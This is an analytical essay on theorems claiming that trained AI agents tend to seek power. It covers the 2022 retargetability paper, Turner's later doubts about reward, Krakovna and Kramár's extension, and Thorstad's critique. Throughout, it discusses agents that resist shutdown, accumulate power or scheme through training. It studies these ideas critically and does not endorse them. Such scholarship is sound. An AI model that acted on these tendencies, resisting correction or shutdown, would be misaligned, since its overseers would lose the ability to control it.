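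Settings that make A and B equally likely count for neither side. If an orbit has no such ties, B is more likely than A in at least n/(n + 1) of its settings, which is two thirds for n = 2 and 99.8 per cent for n = 500. This answers the open question about a million swaps. The supplement also proves the corresponding result for optimal policies. If going right offers 500 copies of the options on the left, then going right is better for at least 500 times as many reward functions as going left.

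The theorem avoids the 2021 paper's assumptions because it does not refer to states, time steps or what the agent can observe. Applying it is still difficult, because it requires showing that a real procedure satisfies the first condition. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that they do not yet see how to do this for partly observable environments with infinitely many states.

The theorem applies to whichever set is B and doesn't mention power either, so the link to power is an interpretation. In Pac-Man, only a player who stays alive can reach the larger set of outcomes, so heading for it keeps options open. For trained policies, the paper keeps the 2021 notion of power. If B is larger for an unrelated reason, the count still holds but has no bearing on power.

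Statements of the form "most settings favour B over A" do not in general combine into a ranking. A reader on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research linked to LessWrong, gave an example with three options and three settings. From most to least likely, the first setting ranks the options Y, Z, X, the second Z, X, Y, and the third X, Y, Z. Two of the three settings then favour X over Y, two favour Y over Z, and two favour Z over X. Election results can form the same kind of cycle. The reader suspected that the main power-seeking results avoid this problem.

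### One ghost, two pieces of fruit

In the paper's running example, Pac-Man ends up caught by a ghost, at a cherry or at an apple. Set A contains the ghost outcome, and set B contains the two fruit outcomes. The supplement shows what different agents would do under each of the six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. The satisficing agent picks at random among the outcomes with a utility of at least 3.

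| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Fruit, if the agent maximises utility | Fruit, if it minimises utility | Fruit, if it satisfices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| | | Average | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The last three columns give the probability that Pac-Man ends up with fruit. The maximiser goes for fruit in four arrangements out of six. The minimiser also goes for fruit in four, though not the same four, because it avoids the ghost whenever something worse is available.

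By contrast, the satisficer strictly favours fruit in only two arrangements, and in the other four the ghost and the fruit are equally likely. The caption in the supplement reports a strict two-thirds majority for every agent in the table, but the satisficer's figures contradict this. The theorem still holds, because it requires only that fruit be favoured in at least twice as many arrangements as the ghost, and the satisficer never favours the ghost.

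The averages in the bottom row, which are not in the supplement, help to explain the two thirds. All three agents consider only the utilities, not which outcome has them, so over the six arrangements they choose each outcome one time in three. Two of the three outcomes are fruit, so they choose fruit two times in three, as would an agent that picked at random. The figure depends on how the modeller divided the outcomes between A and B, not on how capable the agent is. The result is therefore very general, but the tendency is not evidence that an agent is pursuing anything.

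### Which ways of choosing qualify

Proposition A.11 in the supplement establishes the tendency for seven rules:

- choosing an option with the highest utility
- choosing at random among the options tied for the highest utility
- choosing an option with the lowest utility
- Boltzmann choice, which makes better options exponentially more likely without ruling out worse ones
- drawing k options at random and taking the best of them
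- satisficing
- quantilizing, or picking at random from the top fraction of options, such as the best tenth

Theorem A.13 extends this to every rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options. Such a rule makes the same choice when the options are relabeled and keep their utilities, and the exchange requires only this property.

For all these rules, B must still contain n copies of A in the sense of the 2021 paper, and each swap must leave the full set of options unchanged. The follow-up therefore drops the requirement of optimality but keeps the symmetry condition that readers of the first paper had found hard to verify. A randomly moving ghost can still violate that condition.

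The results on satisficing and quantilizing matter because optimising less hard is a natural way to avoid the dangers of a maximiser. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in 2016 as a safer alternative. Proposition A.11 implies that limited optimisation isn't enough to remove the tendency to seek power. But a quantilizer draws from a base distribution over options, and the proof covers only the uniform one. The authors conjecture the same result for base distributions that give every option in B at least as much probability as any option in A. A designer worried about power-seeking would instead choose a distribution concentrated on harmless options, which neither the proof nor the conjecture covers.

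The paper also analyses a simple learner that has 100 trials to choose among five actions with fixed but unknown rewards. It usually takes the action that looks best so far, but explores with probability ε. It learns an action's reward from a single try, so it ends up choosing the best action if it has tried it at least once. The probability of this is at least 1 − (1 − ε/4)^100. The proof that the learner is retargetable with n = 4, from one action to the other four, relies on this probability being close to 1. The lower bound is about 92 per cent when ε = 0.1, but only 22 per cent when ε = 0.01. The proof therefore needs a reasonable amount of exploration, which the supplement doesn't state.

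### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli use *Montezuma's Revenge* to show how the theorem might apply to something larger. In this Atari adventure game, the player avoids traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. Rewards are so rare that the game was long a hard test for learning algorithms. Turner and Tadepalli did not train an agent on it. Their analysis combines proof and argument, and it relies on other people's results for what existing algorithms can do.

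The analysis begins with the first move, when the player stands on a platform and can go up, down, left or right, or jump. Let A be "down" and B the other four actions. An agent that takes the action with the highest immediate reward is retargetable with n = 4, since swapping the reward for "down" with that of any other action redirects the agent from "down" to that action. In every orbit, then, at least four times as many reward functions favour B as favour A. This result is proved, but it has little to do with power.

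The theorem can even predict that an agent tends to die. Suppose the player dies unless it goes down the ladder. An agent trained with rewards on actions still tends to choose something other than "down", and so tends to die, while one with rewards on later outcomes tends to go down, because survival leads to more outcomes. Both conclusions follow from the same theorem, with different choices of parameter and outcome sets. Anyone applying the theorem to a real system therefore has to determine first what the system's parameter controls.

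The next step considers an agent that maximises the reward of whatever is on the screen at step 1,000, where a reward function can give any number to any screen. The reachable screens that require leaving the first room should far outnumber the rest, because the game has other rooms and many combinations of points and items to collect in them. Turner and Tadepalli call this argument semi-formal, and they do not count the screens. The supplement proves that if the first group is larger, the agent tends to leave the room, with n equal to the ratio of the two groups' sizes, rounded down.

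That proof has to account for players who leave the room, come back and wait there, since their final screen may not show that they left. Some final screens can be reached only by leaving, so a player is at least as likely to leave as to end on one of them. A tendency to end on those screens therefore implies a tendency to leave.

A reward that adds up fixed amounts for the items in the player's inventory is more realistic than an arbitrary reward for every screen. The parameter is then just four weights, one each for keys, swords, torches and amulets. In the first public version of the paper, Turner and Tadepalli report that an agent that maximises this reward still tends to leave, with n = 3. The published main text goes straight on to learning algorithms, and its claims about behaviour in the game are informal from that point.

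DQN, an early deep reinforcement-learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the first room. No choice of item weights changes that, so DQN isn't retargetable away from the room. Turner and Tadepalli contrast it with a hypothetical algorithm that can explore three more rooms. In the first room, the agent can finish with nothing or with a key. If it explores further, it can also finish with a sword or with both items. The items have distinct positive weights. They argue that if the agent stays, the key must be worth more than the sword, and swapping those two weights makes the agent leave to get the sword.

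This argument relies, without justification, on an assumption about how the algorithm learns. With positive weights, a sword and a key together are always worth more than a key alone, so an algorithm that found the best inventory would leave under every allowed setting, and there would be nothing to swap. The swap matters only for a learner that falls short of the best inventory, and the argument assumes that such a learner will pursue whichever single item is worth more. The conclusion may well be right if that assumption holds.

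Turner and Tadepalli then suggest that Go-Explore, an algorithm that explores the game much more thoroughly, is probably even more retargetable. They speculate that impressive algorithms are often impressive because people can retarget them. They also describe an agent that gets a reward of 1 for staying at the start and 0 for everything else. Any reasonable algorithm learns to stay there, but if the designer moves the reward to the end of the game, only a very capable algorithm learns to finish the game.

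Extending this to the real world requires more than exploration. The authors speculate that a highly capable trained agent may pursue goals represented inside it, and that different reward settings would instil different goals. If so, they write, advanced reinforcement learning will train policies that tend to seek power for most reward settings. Neither supposition is part of theorem 3.6. They also conjecture, without proof, that a procedure converging on one that tends to seek power will itself show that tendency after some finite time. This would cover value iteration, a standard method that reaches an optimal policy only in the limit.

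### Most settings, and the setting someone picks

If a developer gives the ghost a utility of 10, a utility-maximising Pac-Man walks into it every time, even though four of the six arrangements would keep him alive. The theorem counts settings within an orbit. It doesn't give the probability that a developer will choose a given setting, or that one training run with that setting will produce an agent that seeks power.

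A participant in a forum exchange about the paper objected that the theorem shows only that many agents drawn from the whole range of settings will seek power, which falls well short of showing that a particular agent probably will. Jannes Elstner, whose article explaining the theorems was under discussion, replied that θ belongs to the training procedure, not the agent, and that the 2022 paper isn't about trained agents. He accepted the objection as it applied to Turner's own work.

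The first half of that reply matches the paper. Turner and Tadepalli define retargetability as a property of the process that trains a policy, and power-seeking as a property of the resulting policy. The process may yield many policies for each setting, and the probabilities in the theorem average over them. The second half is harder to reconcile with the paper, because Turner and Tadepalli repeatedly draw conclusions about trained agents. But clarifying what θ belongs to doesn't remove the objection, because a developer still trains with one setting and deploys the result.

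The count would be more informative if developers chose blindly. Someone who doesn't know which settings lead to which outcomes is roughly drawing from the orbit at random, and it would be rash to expect to land in the minority. But developers know something about their reward functions, and they can test the result and change the setting. The learning process may also favor some goals over others. The same participant pointed out that if it does, counting settings no longer gives the answer. The theorem is still true in that case, but turning it into a probability requires weights for the settings, which the paper doesn't provide.

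The authors do not claim to have proved that people will build misaligned agents that seek power over the world. They list three situations in which their results are either no cause for concern or don't apply. The agent's goals may match human interests, as with a robot map-maker that people want to keep running. The procedure may not be retargetable. Or it may be retargetable only over immediate actions, which they consider less worrying and also less useful. The list omits the case the objection depends on, a retargetable procedure whose developer has picked one of the minority settings.

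In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Krakovna and Kramár try to narrow the gap by considering only goals consistent with the rewards used in training, rather than the full range of reward functions. Thorstad examines how the 2022 theorem and others bear on existential risk in *What power seeking theorems do not show*.

### The poster and the revisions

NeurIPS accepted *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* for its main conference track and lists it as a poster. The labels may not be comparable across years, so this is not necessarily a step down from the spotlight of 2021. Paper Copilot's *neurips 2022 statistics*, an independent tally, splits the accepted papers of 2021 into 2,019 posters, 260 spotlights and 55 talks, but has no such split for 2022. A fact sheet from NeurIPS (2022) counts 2,905 accepted papers out of 9,634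 full submissions, which is about 30 per cent, although the sheet gives the rate as 20 per cent.

The OpenReview record with the 2022 scores, questions, author replies and decision was not available, so the reviewers' concerns cannot be compared with those from 2021. NeurIPS scheduled reviewing for 13 June to 11 July 2022 and notified authors on 14 September. Turner and Tadepalli posted their first version on 27 June, during the review period. The public drafts show how the text changed. In the published paper, Turner and Tadepalli thank the anonymous reviewers for feedback but do not identify which changes, if any, came from it.

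| | First version, June 2022 | Published paper |
|---|---|---|
| What the 2021 paper showed | most reward functions "incentivize seeking power" | most reward functions "have optimal policies which seek power" |
| Better algorithms are more retargetable | the paper "explains how" | the paper "speculates that" |
| Powerful techniques and power-seeking agents | they "will (eventually)" train them | they "may (eventually)" train them |
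| Training procedures that pose the risk, in the abstract | "highly retargetable" ones | "retargetable" ones |

The first three changes make the claims more careful, but the last broadens them by relaxing the conditions under which a procedure might train dangerous agents.

A more substantial revision concerns the role of reward. In June, the authors predicted that learned policies would seek power to the extent that they optimise the reward function they were trained on. The published version replaces this prediction with the explicitly speculative passage about goals inside the agent. A new footnote, which cites an essay Turner had written that year, explains that reward changes a network during training but does not ensure that the trained agent will pursue reward in new situations. Applying the theorem to real systems therefore takes more steps, because the parameter that developers control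 is no longer assumed to be the agent's goal.

Other changes made the paper easier to follow. The June version introduced retargetability with playing cards in two boxes and a dialogue between Alice and Bob. Bob objected that an agent could ignore its parameter and choose on a whim, and Alice replied that interesting agents don't work that way. The published version uses Pac-Man instead. It also fixes a garbled "if" clause in the simple definition and adds a section on prior work and the admission about partly observable environments.

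As in 2021, the authors softened much of the wording but kept some of the boldest claims. Both versions conclude that once training becomes sufficiently advanced, "the trained agents will tend to seek power over the world."

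## The lead author's later judgment of both papers

Turner later criticized what his theorems are about, but not their proofs. He came to think that optimal policies are a poor guide to trained systems, and that he had misunderstood what reward does in training. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, had made versions of both points to him in a forum thread well before Turner accepted them.

### The exchange with Richard Ngo

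Turner had claimed in the thread that most reward functions lead to agents with strong convergent instrumental goals. Ngo answered that this depends on how the agent develops. If an agent can already plan far ahead but has no goals yet, training it on a random reward function probably would give it such goals. But a neural network that starts from random settings would probably get stuck early in mediocre behaviour and never form anything like a goal. Ngo thought people paid too much attention to the case of the agent that can already plan. Developers also control the rewards throughout training, so he found it plausible that they could build intelligent agents without large-scale ambitions.

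Turner agreed that the path of training matters and said he had mostly been discussing optimal policies. Ngo then said it was misguided to think about optimal policies at all. He argued that a human who was optimal for reproductive fitness would probably be born knowing arbitrarily large amounts of information, and that this doesn't help anyone predict how people behave.

Turner disagreed, replying that people often train agents with algorithms that provably converge to an optimal policy, and that theorems about optimal behaviour are easier to prove than theorems about nearly optimal behaviour. He compared his model to the physicist's spherical cow, a simple model to which one later adds the details that matter. Ngo answered that some simplifications describe a different phenomenon altogether. He gave the example of a modeller who can make the cow spherical only by giving it infinite weight,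 and who then predicts that it will swallow the hill.

Ngo's last substantive message came closest to what Turner would later believe. He wrote that instrumental convergence is about how an agent pursues the goals it has learned, and that the goals agents might learn are very different from the reward functions used to train them. Neural networks might easily learn to follow rules and rarely learn to plan towards outcomes, in which case agents could do well on almost any reward function without developing convergent instrumental goals. Turner accepted that this was an important consideration, but he remained "highly skeptical" that the idealised theory made anyone reason worse.

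He later added a note to the thread saying that Ngo had been "very right" and that he himself had been "very wrong to disagree". He wrote that not listening was a serious error that had made his work "way less impactful".

### Does convergence to the optimum help?

In a footnote, Turner pointed out a weakness in his own reply about convergence. The proofs he had in mind are for tabular algorithms, which store a separate entry for each state or each action in a state, and he conceded that "no one uses those for real stuff". Ngo added that hardly any of the non-trivial theory carries over to function approximation, where a network estimates values for states it has never seen. Practically no interesting agent therefore has a convergence guarantee.

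The guarantee is also weak where it applies. In its standard form, it requires the learner to try every action in every state over and over. A world described by 100 yes-or-no facts has 2^100 states, or about 10^30. The learner can also keep trying actions that lead to shutdown only if somebody keeps restarting it, but in the theorems the agent never leaves a terminal state.

Appendix C of the 2021 paper describes an environment with an astronomical number of actions, where Turner and colleagues put two terminal states on the left and three on the right. Both states on the left are easy to find, but a learner that explores at random will almost certainly find only one on the right. Optimal policies therefore tend to go right, where there are more terminal states, while a realistic learner tends to go left, where it finds more of them.

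With independent uniform rewards and average reward, the calculation comes out as follows:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| POWER, counting every terminal state | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| Share of reward arrangements in which the move is optimal | 2/5 | 3/5 |
| POWER, counting only the terminal states the learner knows | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Share in which the learner makes the move | 2/3 | 1/3 |

So going right is optimal for most reward functions, but a learner that picks the best outcome it knows will usually go left. A tabular algorithm with a convergence proof would eventually go right, but too late to matter. The 2022 paper's conjecture is that a converging procedure shows the tendency after some finite time, but that time could be just as long.

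I think Turner made a better argument elsewhere in the thread. He proposed defining power and instrumental convergence relative to the policies a given algorithm produces. He argued that an agent doesn't need to find the optimum to avoid shutdown. People can usually think of something better than dying for a randomly chosen reward function, so a reasonably intelligent agent should be able to as well. This avoids the problem in the table because it only requires that some better alternative be easy to find. But it still assumes that the agent is trying to get the reward.

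### Reward as a training signal

In September 2021, Turner's doubts were about how people should design agents. He told Daniel Filan in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021) that objective maximization seemed an "unnatural or improper frame" for getting the alignment properties people want from a transformative AI. He based this partly on the 2021 paper. Its theorems suggest what a system will tend to choose if a designer gives it a rule for ranking outcomes and it searches all possible outcomes for the best one. He was then using the theorems as a reason not to build such systems.

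His 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target" raised a different question, which is whether reinforcement learning produces such systems in the first place. The argument starts from what reward does in the update rule. In a simplified form, common methods change a network's weights w after it takes action a in state s by

w ← w + α · Adv(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s).

Here π(a | s) is the probability the network assigns to the action, and the gradient ∇ log π is the change in the weights that would make the action more likely. The designer sets the step size α. Adv, the advantage, is computed from the rewards and measures how much better the action turned out than expected. Reward therefore determines how strongly and in which direction each experience changes the network. The rule does not require the network to represent the reward or to have it as a goal.

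In the five-state world, the start leads left to A or right to a junction with B and C beyond it. If B has the highest reward, one network might learn the habit "go right, then take the door to B". Another might learn to predict the reward in each place and go wherever it is highest. Both behave identically in training, so they collect the same reward. If someone then moves the high reward to A without any further training, only the second network's strategy could lead it left.

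The proofs hold despite this argument because they define an optimal policy as whichever policy scores best, so shuffling the rewards must change the best policy accordingly. A trained policy changes only if training turns the new rewards into new behaviour, and even then the agent's behaviour in an unfamiliar situation depends on what it learned, not on the reward function. So even if most reward functions make avoiding shutdown optimal, it doesn't follow that an agent trained on one of them will probably avoid shutdown.

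The update rule tends to increase reward during training, and a policy trained for long enough can come close to the optimum on familiar tasks. The gap between trained and optimal policies is more serious in situations that training never covered, such as a system's first real opportunity to prevent people from switching it off. The 2021 paper's discussion of shutdown is meant to help explain that situation.

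Turner has gone further and claimed that nobody has ever used reinforcement learning to train an artificial system that intentionally seeks to maximise reward. A later system could prove this empirical claim false without affecting the point about the update rule. He considers the human brain the strongest evidence on the other side, because brains do a kind of reinforcement learning and people often care to some degree about something closely tied to their own reward.

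### Disclaimers in the paper and on the post

Turner has said that he updated the 2021 paper with disclaimers about the role of reward, and that this left it "at least passable in this regard". He did not describe the change as a correction to the theorems. He didn't say which version added the disclaimers, but it was most likely the tenth arXiv version, from January 2023.

There was good reason for the accepted version to carry such a warning. Turner and colleagues call optimal policies a reasonable formalisation of "highly intelligent agents". They also explain why someone might be unsure which reward function an agent will optimise, and one of their examples is reward shaping. But engineers add shaping rewards to guide learning and don't usually intend them as the agent's goal.

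The abstract also differs. In the conference proceedings, Turner and colleagues write of agents seeking power in pursuit of "the objectives we specify for them", while the arXiv version has "their objectives". The arXiv wording is safer because it doesn't imply that an agent adopts the objective its designers wrote down. The change may be unrelated to the disclaimers, though, and the abstract of the 2022 paper still has the longer phrase.

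On 16 May 2023, Turner put a warning at the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his original forum post about the theorems. He called the post "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He wrote that it gave a "cripplingly unrealistic" picture of reward functions and that he expected it to harm readers' intuitions unless they had already absorbed his essay on reward.

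The post does conflate the two ideas. It opens with three agents whose utility functions favour paperclips, blue webcam pixels and people looking happy, respectively. If they maximised those functions, all three would have reasons to resist shutdown and gain computing power. But the post's definition of POWER averages over reward functions "which we might give an agent", so it has moved from goals an agent already has to numbers that designers supply. If reward doesn't become the agent's goal, a result about one doesn't automatically apply to the other.

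Turner judged the 2022 paper more kindly. He said that the 2021 paper makes the mistake about reward "super strongly" and that the 2022 paper makes it less, partly because it discusses utility functions and learned policies, and partly because he edited it after noticing the error. He thought it had a chance of applying to realistic agents and training processes, and that it was the better paper for communicating concerns about power-seeking to the wider machine-learning community. This comparison seems right, although the 2022 paper's claims about learned policies are mostly informal. But Turner also thought the usual worries about utility maximisation were subtly misguided, and whenever he imagined posting the paper, he felt that it would make things worse.

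### "Irrelevant counting arguments"

Turner's harshest judgment is in a 2024 essay that began as a memo for a retreat. The essay mainly criticizes an argument that future AI systems will probably scheme, meaning pretend to share human aims while pursuing others. Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, had set out the argument in a report. According to this argument, many different goals would lead a schemer to behave well in training, while a non-schemer needs fairly specific goals to do so. "More" schemers therefore get high reward, so other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

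The essay replies that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalise. Caballero and colleagues (2022) trained a network to add four-digit numbers using 992 examples. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit all the examples is 19,999 to the power of 99,999,008. Almost all of them give wrong answers on new pairs, but the network learned to add. Training doesn't pick among these functions at random, so counting them doesn't show what a network will learn.

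In a footnote, Turner calls himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and says he wrote two, the 2021 and 2022 papers. He also says that thinking of reinforcement learning as reward maximisation led him to misdirect thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems.

The comparison is a little unfair to the 2022 paper. The addition example counts the functions that one training run might return, while the 2022 theorem counts the settings a developer might choose. The theorem's probabilities can already include all the biases of the training process. The objection to the theorem is that developers don't choose settings at random, which the addition example doesn't address.

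Turner doesn't reject every kind of counting. He cites evidence that the share of possible weight settings that implement a function is a good guide to how likely training is to find that function. Evan Hubinger, another defender of arguments about scheming, replied that his own arguments had always counted weight settings or used a formal measure of simplicity. Turner answered that nobody understands the space of weight settings well enough to make the first kind of argument, and that the formal measure is irrelevant to neural networks.

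### What he still defends

Turner still calls the theorems beautiful. He said he was proud of the 2021 paper and thought it was well written within its scope. In the note on his exchange with Ngo, he said the theorems do tell us something interesting, but about utility functions *inside* an agent that plans using its own model of the world. He also thought the 2022 results were informative about decision-makers that "care about things", such as one that chooses plans by how many diamonds they lead to.

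On this reading, the theorems apply only to agents that already compare outcomes in this way, and they can't establish whether training produces such an agent or what goals it would have.

Turner still saw risks from AI. He had once counted the 2021 paper's gloomier tone about AI risk in its favour, but in September 2024 he added that he no longer felt so gloomy about technical alignment and that most of the risk he saw came from misuse. In his 2024 essay, he worries about people turning models into agents and giving them large-scale projects, and about competitive pressure to automate economic decisions. The essay explicitly excludes systems that developers deliberately train to be autonomous, so it is less reassuring now that developers train many systems to act as agents. No known statement from 2025 or 2026 by Turner or any of his co-authors revises his verdict on the two papers.

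## Later papers that extend or dispute the theorems

Turner came to think that theorems about reward functions reveal little about the goals an agent learns in training. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár of DeepMind tried to extend the power-seeking argument to those goals in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (April 2023). They hold one training run fixed and ask which goals are consistent with everything the agent did in it.

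### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramár assume that the agent learns a goal, which they represent as a reward function that may differ from the one its designers used. Their "training-compatible goal set" contains every reward function under which the trained agent's actions are optimal in every state it visited during training. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the far end of the training levels, so the same moves were optimal whether the reward was for reaching the coin or for reaching the end of the level. Both reward functions therefore belong to the set. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

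Training does not determine the rewards of states the agent never visited. Krakovna and Kramár use this to apply the 2022 theorem. They take the goals compatible with training as the allowed settings, Θ, and shuffle only the rewards of unvisited states, so that a shuffled goal is still compatible with training.

They then put the agent in a new situation, where one action leads with certainty to a shutdown state and the others lead elsewhere. Some of the states it can reach are "recurrent", meaning that it can keep returning to them. In this model the shutdown state pays its reward once, whereas in the 2021 paper an agent in a terminal state collects the reward at every step. Let V be the discounted number of visits the agent can make to a recurrent state, on a scale where the single visit to shutdown counts as 1. The proof has three steps:

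1. Suppose shutdown is optimal for some goal. Its reward must then be at least V times that of the recurrent state, since otherwise the agent would do better by going there.
2. If V is greater than 1, it follows that shutdown has the higher reward.
3. Swap the two rewards. The agent can now collect the higher reward V times by staying on, or the lower reward once by shutting down, so shutdown is no longer optimal.

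Each recurrent state with V above 1 provides its own swap, and each swap produces a different goal. With n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in the set favour avoiding shutdown, ignoring ties. The number n grows as the agent becomes more patient. If the agent can reach a state in k steps and then stay there, V is γ^(k−1)/(1 − γ). This is above 1 for states up to 22 steps away when γ = 0.9, and up to 459 steps away when γ = 0.99.

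The paper ends with a list of assumptions. The agent learns a goal, and training picks that goal uniformly at random from the compatible set. The environment has finitely many states and actions, the discount rate is high, and rewards are never negative. The agent can't get from the new situation to any state it visited in training.

The sign of the rewards matters because engineers often give an agent a small penalty per step to make it finish quickly. Suppose the agent can enter a working state with a reward of −1 per step and stay there, or shut down for a single reward of −3. With γ = 0.9, the discounted return is −10 for staying on and −3 for shutting down. After the swap, the returns are −30 and −1, so shutdown is optimal both times and the proof fails. The 2021 theorems don't have this weakness, because in them a terminal state keeps giving its reward at every step, like any other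 state the agent stays in.

The claim that shuffled goals still fit the training also requires that the new situation be unreachable from the training states, a condition missing from the list. Otherwise, the agent may have passed up an action during training that leads to an unvisited state. If the shuffle gives that state a high reward, the untried action becomes the best one, and the new goal no longer fits what the agent did. Separate game levels meet this condition, but a room that a robot could have entered during training does not.

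Krakovna and Kramár's main addition to retargetability is a new meaning for θ. In the 2022 paper, θ is a setting that a developer chooses, so one could object that developers don't choose at random. Krakovna and Kramár take the developer's choice as given and count the goals it leaves open. But they assume that training carries no information about the states involved in the shutdown decision. If designers include shutdown in the training, the shutdown state is no longer unvisited, and the proof doesn't apply.

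### A mouse, a maze and a uniform draw

In a forum exchange with Krakovna, Turner argued against the assumption that training draws a goal uniformly. His example was a network trained to steer a mouse to cheese in a maze, with the cheese always in the five-by-five corner at the top right. On new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the network tended to head for the top right and searched for cheese more strongly once it was there. Turner had predicted roughly this before he saw the results. But the training-compatible set includes every pattern of rewards on the new mazes, such as a reward only for standing at the bottom left, and most of these patterns would have sent the mouse somewhere else. Someone who assumed a uniform draw would therefore have given this behavior almost no probability.

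Krakovna agreed that the set of goals that fit the training doesn't predict how a network will generalise, at least when the new situations are wholly separate from the training. She claimed only that one can predict power-seeking without knowing which of these goals the agent has, since most of them favour it. She added that the paper concerns standard reinforcement learning and wasn't meant to cover large language models. Another participant defended a weaker reading, on which the agent only has to behave as if it were optimising some reward function that fits the training, and doesn't need to represent reward internally.

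That weaker reading answers part of Turner's complaint, which was about networks that supposedly store a reward function and maximise it. It doesn't justify assuming that goals are drawn uniformly. Krakovna is right that one might predict a tendency without predicting the goal, but her figure of n/(n + 1) assumes all compatible goals are equally likely, and the maze network is evidence that they aren't. Turner accepted that power-seeking follows from the paper's assumptions. He still expected instrumental convergence from agents with goals, and denied only that this proof gives a reason to expect it.

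### How much convergence does the argument need?

In a November 2024 working paper, Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, instead asks what the theorems contribute to the case that AI threatens humanity's existence. He takes that case from Joe Carlsmith, who argues that by 2070 it will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents, and that people will have strong incentives to do so. Carlsmith also argues that aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. In his argument, some of the misaligned agents will seek power over people, this will scale up until all of humanity is disempowered, and that will be an existential catastrophe.

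Instrumental convergence supports the middle of this argument. If power helps with nearly every goal, designers will struggle to find a useful goal for which it doesn't help, and misaligned agents will have a reason to seek it. Thorstad thinks that people run together three claims of very different strength:

| Claim | What it asserts |
|---|---|
| Goal Realization | Certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations |
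| Goal Pursuit | A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things |
| Catastrophic Goal Pursuit | A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity |

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Goal Realization therefore doesn't establish Goal Pursuit. Most people pursue money to some extent, but very few try to take over the world, so Goal Pursuit doesn't establish the catastrophic version either. Thorstad holds that Carlsmith's argument needs the catastrophic version.

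That may be slightly more than Carlsmith's argument needs. Its premise is that *some* misaligned systems will seek power in high-impact ways, and a single sufficiently capable system might be enough. But a claim about only some systems lacks the appeal of instrumental convergence, which was supposed to give a reason to expect power-seeking from agents in general.

### Five challenges and the replies to them

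Thorstad calls the 2021 theory the Orbital Markov Model, after the orbits it uses to count reward functions. He raises five challenges to it, and a few published papers contain material that could be used to reply.

He calls the first one premise shifting. On his reading, the theorems most directly support the claim that an agent *whose goals would disempower humanity* will probably resist shutdown. This answers people who say that we could always switch a dangerous system off, but it gives no reason to expect dangerous goals in the first place. Turner and colleagues only conjecture the missing link, that optimal policies accumulate resources to the detriment of others. Thorstad considers two ways to fill it in:

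- An agent that wants to keep its options open might need resources, and might need to stop people from closing options off. Thorstad answers with the work of the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who in "Instrumental Divergence" also finds some bias towards preserving options. But Gallow argues that disempowering people may close options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with.
- The agent might seek POWER for its own protection. But POWER measures how well an agent can do at its goals, and an agent that regards shutdown as the best outcome can do perfectly well by shutting down.

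None of these papers gives the direct answer that Corollary 6.14 isn't limited to agents with catastrophic goals, so in the environments it covers, people could lose the ability to correct an agent whose goals are only slightly wrong. Tarsney (2025) published another part of the answer in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He argues that when agents want different things and won't defer to one another, one agent can get its way only if the others can't prevent it, so power must be at least partly rivalrous. He leaves to future work the question of when this leads to disempowering others. Even with both replies, no theorem covers the step from refusing a correction to taking over the world.

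Thorstad's second objection, the "wise fool problem", is that the theory uses simple reinforcement learning to model agents that are supposedly clever enough to overpower humanity. Psychologists regard simple reinforcement learning as a badly incomplete account of human thought. A sophisticated agent might weigh the reasons for and against shutdown instead of treating it as one state among many.

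This objection seems the weakest of the five. An MDP describes the problem an agent faces, and a theorem about optimal policies holds however the agent works out its policy, whether by trial and error or by careful reasoning. Thorstad distinguishes the function that training rewards from whatever an agent comes to optimise internally, but that distinction supports this reply as much as it supports the objection. Turner and Tadepalli had already published a partial version of the reply when they extended the power-seeking tendency to every rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the options. Good reasoning might still change an agent's *values*, but Thorstad raises that possibility in a separate challenge.

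Thorstad's third challenge, designer neutrality, is that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who build the agent. He argues that a count of shuffled reward functions can't describe how a given agent behaves, because an agent maximises its own expected reward regardless of how it would have acted under a shuffled one. The count must therefore be about how easily designers or environments could have produced a shuffled reward function, which is a substantive claim about human incompetence and needs an argument. Thorstad adds that, according to Gallow, weak assumptions support convergence on only three things: preserving options, preserving current goals, and leaving less of the future to chance.

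There are two published replies. Krakovna and Kramár allow designers to train as they wish and consider only what the training leaves undetermined, though their proof then needs the uniform draw. Tarsney treats designer neutrality as a deliberate first step, in which the argument starts from ignorance and convergence establishes a default tendency. The second step adds the premise that nobody can be very confident before deployment of having trained that tendency out. The argument therefore depends on alignment being difficult. Tarsney doesn't defend the added premise and says it is unclear whether alignment will turn out to be hard.

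One of the challenges is about threat durability, or whether a simple fix would remove the danger. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave. Once inside, the agent can move from any state to any other in one step. Each state represents a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so the 2021 theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there.

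Replacing A in the five-state world with a Dreamland of 98 states, in any of which the agent can stay, shows how strong the effect is. Counting B and C, the agent now has 100 places to settle. With average reward, Dreamland contains the best one in 98 per cent of the arrangements.

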